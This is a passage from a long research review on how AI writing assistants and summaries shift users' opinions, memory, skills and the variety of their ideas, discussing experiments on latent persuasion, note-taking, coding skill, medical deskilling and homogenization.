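Finally, participants adapted the text they had accepted by shortening it, changing a word or adding an example from their own lives, but they usually kept the main idea. Even when they disagreed outright with the assistant, its text could determine what they wrote about. Two participants wrote rebuttals of points they had not planned to discuss.

Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. The writer decides whether she agrees with a suggested sentence instead of working out what she thinks about the subject. Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. A researcher has the same difficulty with a drafted sentence such as "The benefit was largest in older patients." She can check whether it is true, but that will not tell her whether age was the most important comparison.

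Later interviews cannot establish how common these habits are, so Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. These logs come from the 2023 experiment, so they do not independently confirm its findings. Of the sessions, 462 were from the control group, which had no assistant. People with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent around 40 seconds of a four-minute task evaluating suggestions.

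Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had roughly four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. Some of this association must run the other way, because the assistant continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone who types a sentence about bullying will see more suggestions about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more reliable. Participants with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and those with the positive assistant devoted more to global connections.

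### Why the opinions move

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to stay close to a starting point they have seen, even one they reject. It would explain why people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions still shifted. It also fits the timing in the 2023 experiment, where posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence and did not lean further later. Good arguments would more plausibly have convinced people gradually. The result with the fixed list is harder to explain by anchoring. People read the list before writing, so the model's position was their starting point too, yet they shifted less. A new anchor at every pause may have a stronger effect than a single one at the beginning, but the experiments did not test this.

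A simpler explanation is ease of expression, meaning that people more often write down an opinion that is already in words. This fits the finding that the fastest writers produced the most slanted posts. Ease of expression may also affect decisions. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which evaluators wrote about job candidates with an assistant's help. When the suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth, evaluators offered "Jennifer" a lower salary than "John". When the suggestions used analytical and confident language, the gap largely disappeared. The researchers attribute this to the words evaluators used, not to any attempt to persuade them. But ease of expression cannot fully explain latent persuasion, because the suggestions saved no typing for those who refused them all.

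According to self-perception theory, people who have no firm view work out what they think partly from what they have said or done. Someone who has just written five sentences against social media may conclude that she is against it. This would explain why the assistant, which shaped the essay as people wrote it, had more influence than the list. It could also explain why opinions shifted among people who accepted no suggestions, because the logs show that suggestions also changed what people wrote in their own words. A participant could therefore refuse every suggestion, still write a slanted essay, and infer her opinion from it. A good test would be to check whether people who refused every suggestion, and whose essays did not lean towards the model's view, kept their original opinions.

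Self-perception theory does not easily explain the death penalty results, since many Americans have long-standing views on the issue and participants' opinions shifted on it too. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might instead adjust the attitude they report to match what they have written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable, or that the model's arguments might come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

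No single mechanism fits all the results. The most plausible account is that suggestions change which topics people consider, ready wording tilts the text further, and people then take the text as a guide to their own opinion. The last step has the least direct evidence, but it matters in practice because, if opinions follow the text, a researcher who ignores every suggestion and keeps her own line of argument should be fairly safe. If anchoring is the main cause, however, merely seeing the suggestions could influence her.

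### Picking up a bias through practice

People can also acquire a system's bias without writing anything. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people saw sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these answers. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time, because favoring the more common answer helps to predict noisy data.

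New participants first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the system's and could change theirs. When the system disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, the share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the system's rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Answering first kept the system from influencing that answer directly, but people still gradually learned its bias and applied it to the next set of faces.

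The drift did not occur when participants saw other people's answers, and it was smaller when they believed that the system's answers came from a person. Glickman and Sharot suggest that AI judgments are easier to learn from because they are more consistent than human ones, and that people also trust them more. Learning from the system was not in itself a mistake, since an accurate system improved participants' judgments. However, participants saw the faces for only half a second, which left little time to reason, and they had no expertise to rely on.

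### Slant that nobody intended

In the opinion experiments, the experimenters instructed the writing assistants to favor one side. Most researchers use a general-purpose model without that instruction, so for them it matters more whether the model's default tendencies have similar effects.

The clearest evidence on opinions comes from readers. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was either given no political instruction or told to take a liberal or conservative perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions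 on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal instruction | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative instruction | 3.36 | −0.13 |

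On these figures, GPT-4o's ordinary summaries moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. But the result is fragile, because when Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, the ordinary summaries had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis found moderate support for no effect. Wikipedia is also only a convenient reference point. If its articles lean slightly one way, a summary that differs from them could be more balanced.

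UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a less political study, in which people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The researchers attribute this to positive framing that the models added unprompted. A summary may also be shorter and clearer than the original review, so framing may not explain the whole difference.

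Writing with an ordinary model can change the position a text takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 participants, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. About half of the 55 had it generate much of their essay. Compared with the control group, these heavy users wrote 68.9% more essays that took neither side. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

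The experiment assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Another limitation is that a model, GPT-4o, classified which essays were neutral. The result suggests that heavy use caused the neutrality but does not establish it.

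Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection in a second test. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, together with experts' comments and the students' own revisions. They had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise the same first drafts using the same comments. The students' changes were small and went in many directions, while the models' changes were larger and mostly went in the same direction, often towards a more favourable view of the cars.

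This happened even when the researchers asked only for corrections to grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the comparison, so the student's conclusion no longer followed. It also removed "perhaps". Such examples are better evidence of altered meaning than the overall measurements, which rely on numerical representations of text and may partly reflect changes in style. The experts' comments might also have led the models to make changes of substance, although Abdulhai and colleagues found that including the comments made the models' revisions less uniform.

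*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of unslanted models, measured how writers come across to others. In the study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political proposals by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the model's paragraph to their own, and about half of those who did said that it expressed their opinion better.

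Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved. They judged writers who had used AI to be more extreme in their politics, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. Writers who had seemed unsure in their own words gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed sure gained fewer than three, so the differences between writers shrank. All three models had similar effects, which were smaller but still clear when a model only rewrote or improved a complete paragraph.

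Some of what Röttger and colleagues call distortion may be better expression, since a clumsy paragraph can understate its writer's opinion. But the writers generally said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme, and many then approved text that did. In a follow-up with 669 people, explicit notices, including one warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, did not lead people to edit more or to prefer their own text more often. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position also had no reliable effect.

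Another method roughly halved the exaggeration. The model wrote several versions, and a trained system picked the one whose apparent position it predicted would be closest to the author's. But authors then preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, apparently because these versions also sounded less confident and less clear. Developers who train models on what users like may therefore have little reason to adopt this method.

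Ordinary models made essays more neutral in the happiness experiment but made authors seem more extreme in the study by Röttger and colleagues. This is probably because the model in the latter study always received the author's opinion and wrote in support of it, while participants in the happiness experiment could ask for an essay without saying what they believed. A model that has not been given a side often presents both. If a researcher asks for a discussion of her results before deciding what they mean, the draft may be more balanced than the evidence warrants. If she asks for a stronger version of her own tentative claim, the draft may sound more certain than she is.

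### Experts, months and ordinary assistants

None of these experiments tested experts writing in their own field. Most participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on a question chosen by somebody else. Researchers know far more about their subjects, revise for weeks and have co-authors who object. One professional writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues resisted the assistant so strongly that he typed quickly to keep it from making suggestions. But Röttger and colleagues found much the same distortions after excluding writers who rated their knowledge of the issue, its importance to them or their confidence below the midpoint of the scale. Although these were laypeople rating themselves, the result gives some reason to doubt that familiarity with a subject is enough protection. Expertise may also help least when it matters most, since researchers often write about questions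 on which nobody has a settled view yet.

The evidence on duration is just as limited. Participants in the 2023 experiment and in those by Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported their opinions in the same session as the writing task. The shifts might fade by the following day or accumulate over months of daily use. The growing bias in the faces experiment makes accumulation plausible, but that experiment covered a few hundred trials of an artificial task. A shift that fades could still have lasting consequences for research, because other people will read the paper after its author's opinion has drifted back. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs persuaded readers slightly more than human ones did, mainly where the assistance had most changed the author's apparent views and qualities.

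The biggest gap in these experiments is that they measured writers' opinions only after the use of deliberately slanted assistants. The experiments with ordinary models measured the text or its readers instead. A direct test would record researchers' views on an open question in their field, randomly assign some of them to draft with an ordinary model, and ask for their views again some weeks later. It would also need to cover more than politics, because in research a model's slant may be toward the best-known explanation or the most common method, which is harder to recognize as an opinion than a position on the death penalty.

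## Experiments on thinking, memory and skill

The writing experiments measured what people believed after a model had helped them. Other experiments measure what people remember, understand and can do by themselves after such help. These abilities are distinct from independent judgment, since someone who remembers her sources poorly can still hold a well-founded view. But she will find it harder to defend that view or notice a model's mistakes. Most participants in these experiments were school pupils, students or members of the public. A few studies tested professionals, but none tested researchers reading in their own field.

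### From less work to weaker checks

When the researcher with ten papers on a blood-pressure drug takes her own notes, she has to decide what each paper found and put it into words. If a model takes the notes, she produces much less of the material herself and will probably remember less of it, because people tend to remember what they have produced better than what they have only read.

Weaker memory makes contradictions harder to notice. To see that the third paper and the eighth disagree about the right dose, a researcher needs to remember both doses at once. If she has an 80% chance of remembering each dose, independently of the other, she can notice the disagreement 64% of the time. If that chance falls to 60%, she can notice it only 36% of the time. Reducing her chance of remembering each dose by a quarter therefore reduces her chance of noticing the disagreement by 44%.

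She is also less able to check the model. Noticing that a summary does not fit what she already knows takes almost no time, but someone who remembers little of the literature has to compare the summary with the paper. That takes longer, and people who use a model to save time may not do it often.

A model given all ten papers might flag the contradiction itself, and more reliably than she would, so the loss matters most where the model fails. The evidence for the steps is also uneven. Many experiments test memory, a few test whether people can find errors, and hardly any test whether they notice contradictions.

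*Cognitive Offloading*, a 2016 review by the psychologists Risko and Gilbert, is the standard account of offloading and treats it as a trade-off. According to the summary of that account in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), offloading improves performance on the task at hand but reduces unaided memory and skill for whatever was offloaded. People also decide when to offload based partly on beliefs about their own abilities, and those beliefs are often wrong.

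Relying on AI instead of memory makes sense for a journal's reference format, which nobody needs to remember. The choice is harder for reading, because a researcher often cannot tell in advance which details, such as a shared patient registry, will matter.

The most famous evidence for this trade-off is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2011, Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later, a finding that became known as the Google effect. Margondai and colleagues note that parts of this work have repeatedly failed to replicate, including in the Social Sciences Replication Project, a large effort to repeat prominent experiments. Yet Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, still call the effect "well-documented". Research on what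 people learn by taking notes provides better evidence that offloading has a downside.

### Notes by hand and by keyboard

Notes can help in two ways. Taking them makes people process the material, which psychologists call encoding, and having them lets people review it later, which is external storage. Notes made by a model still provide external storage but remove most of the encoding, so how much people lose by using them depends on how much encoding helps.

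In *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Keyboard*, Mueller and Oppenheimer (2014) compared taking notes on a laptop with taking them by hand. Most students type faster than they write by hand, so typing lets them take down more of a lecture word for word, while writing by hand makes them select and condense. In the first experiment, 65 Princeton students took notes on a fifteen-minute talk and answered questions on it about half an hour later, without reviewing their notes. Typed notes averaged 310 words and handwritten notes 173. About 15% of the three-word sequences in the typed notes matched the lecture exactly, compared with 9% in the handwritten ones.

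Both groups did equally well on questions of fact, but the typists did worse on conceptual questions, such as how Japan and Sweden differ in their approaches to equality. In a second experiment, with 151 students in Los Angeles, Mueller and Oppenheimer asked some of the typists to use their own words. The request had no effect on how much they copied.

Later studies weakened the result. Urry and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet*, repeated the first experiment with 142 participants. The typists again wrote more and copied more, but they did no worse on the quiz, and pooling eight similar studies gave much the same result. But Flanigan, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), in *Typed Versus Handwritten Lecture Notes and College Student Achievement*, combined 24 studies of 3,005 college students and found an advantage for handwriting of about a quarter of a standard deviation,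 which would put the average student who writes by hand ahead of roughly 60% of those who type. Four earlier meta-analyses had reached conflicting conclusions and left it unclear whether reviewing the notes strengthens the advantage or removes it.

These studies are only an indirect guide to AI. A student who copies a lecture on a laptop still has to listen, choose and type, which is far more than someone who receives finished notes has to do. Slamecka and Graf described a more relevant finding in *The Generation Effect* (1978). People who had to produce a word from a clue, such as "fast" from "rapid" and the letter f, later remembered it better than people who had only read both words.

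However, producing one word is a much simpler task than condensing a paper. Mueller and Oppenheimer cite older experiments in which students who copied text did worse than those who paraphrased it, especially on questions that required them to connect ideas. In their own data, students who copied less also scored higher. But Urry and colleagues found that this link was not robust in their replication, and Flanigan and colleagues cite another study that found no link. The evidence that producing material aids memory is strong for simple items and mixed for lecture notes.

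### Notes made by a model

Very few experiments have compared AI-made notes with people's own. The closest is *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which 30 university students watched three lecture videos of about nine minutes each. For one video, the software supplied a running transcript; for another, a short summary roughly every 15 seconds; and for the third, finished, structured notes every minute or two. Students could drag any of this into their own notes, edit it or ignore it. They then took a test without their notes, and afterwards revised their answers with the notes in front of them.

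| What the software supplied | Score without notes | Score after using notes | Share of inserted AI passages that students edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 11.9 | 13.3 | 26% |
| Short summaries | 13.9 | 15.3 | 40% |
| Finished notes | 10.3 | 12.1 | 8% |

Students learned least with the finished notes. The result of the second test is more surprising, because complete, well-organized notes should help most when people can consult them. Perhaps students who had not organized the material themselves did not know what to look for. Students nonetheless rated the finished notes well above the transcript for quality and enjoyment, and were more inclined to use them again.

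The results with the transcript complicate the case for doing everything oneself. Students scored about two points lower with the transcript than with short summaries, even though they mostly ignored the transcript and 19 of them typed all of their notes by hand. They said that reading the transcript during the lecture took a lot of effort, which may have left less attention for the lecture itself. A moderate amount of help seems to have been better than very little, perhaps because the short summaries gave students less to write down but still left them to decide what mattered.

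Chen and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so their experiment cannot show how finished notes compare with an ordinary notebook. The finished notes also arrived up to two minutes after the lecturer had made a point, when students were already listening to something else, and this delay could account for part of the difference between the conditions. Ten of the students typed their own notes even when finished ones were available, so the scores understate or overstate the effect of using finished notes, depending on who those students were.

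*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment comparing note-taking with chatbot use. It analysed results from 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools. Each pupil studied two short history passages, on apartheid and the Cuban Missile Crisis. For one passage, every pupil used a chatbot that could explain or summarize it. For the other, about half only took notes, and the rest also used the chatbot. Three days later, the pupils took a test they had not been told about.

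Pupils scored 4.9 out of 12 for comprehension when they had taken notes and 4.0 when they had used only the chatbot. For remembering what the passage stated, they scored 10.8 and 8.8 out of 20. Both differences are about 0.4 standard deviations. Using both methods was slightly better than using only the chatbot, but the advantage was much smaller than for notes alone. More pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking than the reverse, and pupils thought the chatbot had helped them more.

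The three-day delay makes this better evidence about learning than a quiz taken minutes later. But no group only read the passages, so the chatbot might have helped a little, though less than note-taking. About half of the pupils often or always took notes when studying, but only about 15% used a chatbot that regularly, so lack of practice may have lowered their scores with the chatbot. The model, GPT-3.5, was also weak by current standards. A better model would explain the passages better but would not give pupils more practice at putting them into their own words.

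*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) describes an experiment on notes that a model writes in the margins of a document. People did not understand more when the technique made them do more of the work, even when those who already knew the subject well were left out. The paper's authors had expected an advantage, as in the two studies above. Readers had the whole document in front of them, so the notes added to their reading and did not replace it. That could explain why it made little difference who wrote the notes. A researcher who reads an AI summary next to the paper may lose much less than one who reads only the summary.

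A master's thesis by Klopukh (2026), *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, suggests that small changes in design matter too. Participants read several passages, then either read them again or studied a guide written by ChatGPT. The guides did not improve test scores more than re-reading did. But participants whose guide had blanks to fill in did better on questions about the missing items, and were less overconfident about how well they had understood the passages. Readers who cannot fill in a blank can notice a gap in their understanding that a fluent summary may hide.

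### Answers in place of sources

In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun asked people to learn about a practical topic, such as how to start a vegetable garden, and then write advice for someone else. Some learned from a model's summary and others from web links. Across experiments with more than 10,000 participants, people who used summaries wrote shorter and less original advice, and other people were less willing to follow it. This happened even when both groups had access to the same core facts.

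That last result matters because it separates the form of the information from its content. Someone who opens five websites has to decide which to believe and how their claims fit together, while someone who reads one summary gets the same facts without making those decisions. However, the experiments measured advice that people wrote soon afterwards, and people with little at stake may simply have put less effort into writing it.

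In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) assigned 80 online participants to learn about nutrition over eight days using either ChatGPT or Google Search with its AI summaries switched off. Participants kept a diary of how they searched and took a test at the end. Only 14 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group completed the study.

The ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 out of 17 and the Google group 12.9. The abstract states that the ChatGPT group learned less, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.069 is one-sided, so it counts only differences in the expected direction. A more conventional two-sided test would give about 0.14. More than half of the participants were missing, so the remaining groups may also have differed from the start in ways that a three-question pre-test would not detect.

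The diaries are more informative than the scores. Google users described checking information against another source in 27 of 140 entries, and ChatGPT users in 3 of 98, two of them by the same person. Google users mentioned judging a source's credibility in 43 entries, and ChatGPT users in none. Diaries record only what people chose to mention, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Readers can compare the sources in a list of websites, but they have nothing to compare a single answer with.

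ChatGPT users also described collecting finished products, such as meal plans and shopping lists, in nearly half of their entries, compared with 6% of the Google entries. On a test question about interpreting a nutrition label, 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group answered correctly. Mittal and colleagues picked out this result after testing each question separately, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. It is still plausible that people who had received meal plans would be worse at judging a food they had not asked about.

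Readers who rely on summaries are also affected by what the summaries leave out. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to check whether the summaries drew broader conclusions. For instance, a paper's finding that a treatment "was effective" in a particular group of patients might become "is effective" in the summary, which reads as a claim about patients in general.

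Most of the models overgeneralized even when Peters and Chin-Yee asked them to be accurate. The worst three, which included DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. However, all ten models date from early 2025 or before, and the percentages may be quite different for the models researchers use now.

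A broad generalization in a summary can be correct, since the treatment may well work for other patients too. But the reader cannot tell whether the authors tested that or the model added it. The errors also tend to go in one direction, so researchers who rely on such summaries are likely to make the same ones.

### Essays and code

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, has probably attracted more public attention than any other study of AI and thinking. In the study, 54 adults wrote short essays using a language model, a search engine or no tool. Each wore an EEG cap, which records electrical activity from the scalp, during three 20-minute sessions over four months. Activity in different parts of the brain was most closely connected in people who wrote unaided and least closely connected in those who used the model.

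The model's users also felt the least ownership of their essays. After the first session, 83% of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. This fits the idea that people remember less of what they did not produce, such as a sentence they pasted in, and brain recordings are not needed to support it.

The EEG results are much harder to interpret. Weaker connectivity during a task is not evidence of damage, since it may only mean that the person was doing a different and easier task, as someone using a calculator does. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at most" and cite a published 2026 comment by Kohrs and colleagues documenting problems in its analysis and reporting. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, point out that only 18 volunteers returned for a further session, in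 which they switched conditions. Only that session could show an effect that outlasts use of the tool, and 18 people are too few to establish one.

*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* (2025) describes a randomized trial from December 2023 that looked for a delayed effect on essay writing and found none. Some of the 50 undergraduates used a language model during a learning phase, and two weeks later all of them wrote an essay without one. Those who had used the model averaged 6.50 and the others 6.23. With so few students, though, the result is compatible with anything from a harm of 1.1 points to a benefit of 1.6, so it rules out only a large loss.

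Programming offers a clearer test, because an examiner can check whether code works and ask why. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomized trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran for Anthropic with 52 software engineers. All the engineers did a basic coding task and could search the web and read instructions, but half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others.

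The gap was particularly large on questions that asked participants to find errors in code. This is the best experimental evidence for the last step in the argument about offloading, since people who cannot find errors cannot check a model's work. The study comes from a company that sells a coding assistant and would presumably have preferred the opposite result. Its participants were professionals, which makes them closer to researchers than most participants in these experiments.

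But the trial measured what the engineers failed to learn from one task, and did not show that they had become worse at anything they could already do. An engineer who never uses that code again may have lost nothing, and one who does could still learn it later. Similarly, a researcher who has a model run an unfamiliar statistical test gets the result but may be unable to say what would have made it invalid.

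### Lapses and lost skills

Most of these results show lapses, which are less serious than deskilling, although people often cite all of them as evidence of it. A lapse is worse performance on one occasion by someone who could have done better, such as a careless reading of a summary. A deskilled person does worse without the tool than she did before she started using it, even when she tries. To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure people's ability before they start using a tool, take the tool away after long use, and give them a reason to do their best. Under these conditions, a lapse should disappear at once, but a lost skill should return only with practice, if at all.

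Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the early studies of AI do not establish a lasting decline after people stop using it. There are also few studies to draw on. Žnidarič and colleagues reviewed research on the harms of digital technology, and only 21 of the 584 empirical papers concerned AI. Those papers relied heavily on self-reports, such as people saying that they think less critically when they use AI. The review deliberately left out benefits, so it cannot show whether the harms outweigh them.

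The best-known evidence of deskilling among professionals comes from medicine. Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 of these procedures. The doctors' clinics introduced an AI system that flags possible adenomas on the screen, but it was available only on some days. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. If the patients were comparable, then in about one patient in seventeen, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

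The main dispute is whether the patients before and after were comparable. The study was observational, and Margondai and colleagues report that the two groups differed in characteristics that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The study included only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent on each examination, which also affects detection. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. If the doctors had become worse at seeing adenomas, both figures should probably have fallen, although a small study could miss such a decline.

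Even if the fall is real, the doctors may have become less careful without AI rather than less skilled. Lenharo quotes the study's explanation that clinicians may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without the system. Such a lapse would have been repeated over hundreds of patients, but a reminder might be enough to prevent it. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of procedures. The study did not follow the doctors through a longer period without AI, which could have shown whether their detection rate recovered.

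An adenoma that a doctor misses through inattention is as dangerous to the patient as one missed through lost skill. Likewise, the reason a literature review is flawed makes no difference to readers who rely on it. But the two causes call for different remedies. Reminders, or a rule that people must check certain things themselves, can address inattention, while lost skills need regular practice without the tool.

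Older technologies provide better examples of lasting loss. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study of cockpit automation by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots' manual skills remained largely intact, but that they became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If the same is true of research, heavy users of AI would still be able to write a clear paragraph or run an analysis, but they would have more trouble working out why a result looks wrong.

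A good deal of evidence also suggests that technology does not generally make people less capable. Benge and Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Two earlier meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. However, a 2020 study linked habitual use of satellite navigation to a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. That decline was in the ability that the tool replaces, as one would expect from the trade-off Risko and Gilbert describe.

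The finding about older adults is the largest by far, but we can infer little from it about researchers who use language models. Some of the association may exist because people with healthy minds find it easier to keep using computers. The technologies were mostly general ones, such as computers and phones, which often give people more to think about. Impairment in old age is also a much more severe outcome than becoming a less critical reader. The finding is good evidence against the idea that screens cause general mental decline, but a researcher could avoid any such decline and still lose the habit of checking whether two papers used the same patients.

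The calculator studies are a closer comparison, because a calculator takes over a specific skill that students would otherwise practise. Margondai and colleagues suggest that language models might be different because they can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but they present this as a hypothesis with limited support. The calculator results also depend on how teachers used calculators in class, and students still had to choose which calculation to perform. A researcher who writes her own argument and asks a model to check the figures is in much the same position as those students, unlike a researcher who also asks the model for the argument.

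Career stage probably matters as much as the tool. The accountants and doctors had learned their work before the software arrived, so they already had a skill they could lose. A doctoral student who has a model summarize papers from her first week may never learn to read them critically. Studies that look for a decline would miss this, because her ability would stay lower than it might have been rather than fall from an earlier level.

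## Experiments on the variety of ideas

The experiments on homogenization compare different people's work, unlike those on memory and skill, which tested people one at a time. Most of the homogenization experiments involve stories, product ideas or uses for everyday objects, which cannot be wrong in the way a research finding can. They are therefore better evidence about whether AI narrows what researchers choose to study than about whether it leads them to make the same errors in their conclusions.

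### Turning variety into a number

To measure variety, researchers usually have a program turn each text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts that the program treats as similar get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers average it over every pair of texts in a group, then compare the averages for people who had AI assistance and people who did not.

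With only two numbers per text, each vector could be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Suppose the arrows for three unassisted texts point at 0, 40 and 90 degrees. The angles between them are 40, 50 and 90 degrees, with cosines of 0.77, 0.64 and 0, so the average similarity is 0.47. If the arrows for three assisted texts point at 20, 40 and 60 degrees, the cosines are 0.94, 0.94 and 0.77, and the average is 0.88. The assisted texts are much more alike, although none is a copy of another.

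Some researchers instead compare each text with the average vector of its group, which produces higher similarity scores. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) scored the same 32 stories both ways, on a scale where 100 means identical. The stories averaged 90.6 when compared with the group average and 82.7 when compared in pairs. Scores from studies that use different methods are therefore hard to compare.

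Cosine similarity can also miss whether two texts agree, which is what matters most to a researcher. "The drug slowed memory loss" and "The drug did not slow memory loss" contradict each other, but a program would probably give them similar vectors because they share a topic and nearly all their words. Two papers can also reach the same conclusion in different words. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, argues that studies of homogenization have rarely separated wording from ideas.

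### Better stories that were more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. In it, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote unaided, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

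Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. Usefulness here meant mainly whether the story suited its readers and could become a published book. The gains went to writers who had done poorly on a short creativity test, while those who had done best gained little.

But the assisted stories were also more similar to their group's average, by 0.87 points out of 100 with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. Wan and Kalman describe the first figure as a 10.7% rise in similarity, which overstates it, because 10.7% is the increase as a share of the range of scores among unaided stories. The score itself rose by only about 1%. All the stories scored close together, though, so even this small rise is about half a standard deviation.

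Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories. Similarly, most of the four researchers in the earlier worked example gained from reading a model's draft, even when the group's estimate got worse.

Wan and Kalman suspected that the stories converged because GPT-4 had produced all the ideas from a standard prompt. They ran a prompt of this kind 30 times, and the resulting plots had an average similarity of 91.0. They then had GPT-4o write plots as ten invented characters, including a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Plots from different characters had an average similarity of 82.9. When 97 people wrote stories, some with access to these plots and some without, the assisted stories were no more alike than the unaided ones.

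This experiment was small, but its margin of error makes an increase as large as the one Doshi and Hauser found unlikely. The more serious problem is that no group received ordinary plots. Wan and Kalman's comparison of varied plots with ordinary ones therefore relies on results from an earlier experiment, which had different participants and an older model.

### Nineteen studies, and what happens afterwards

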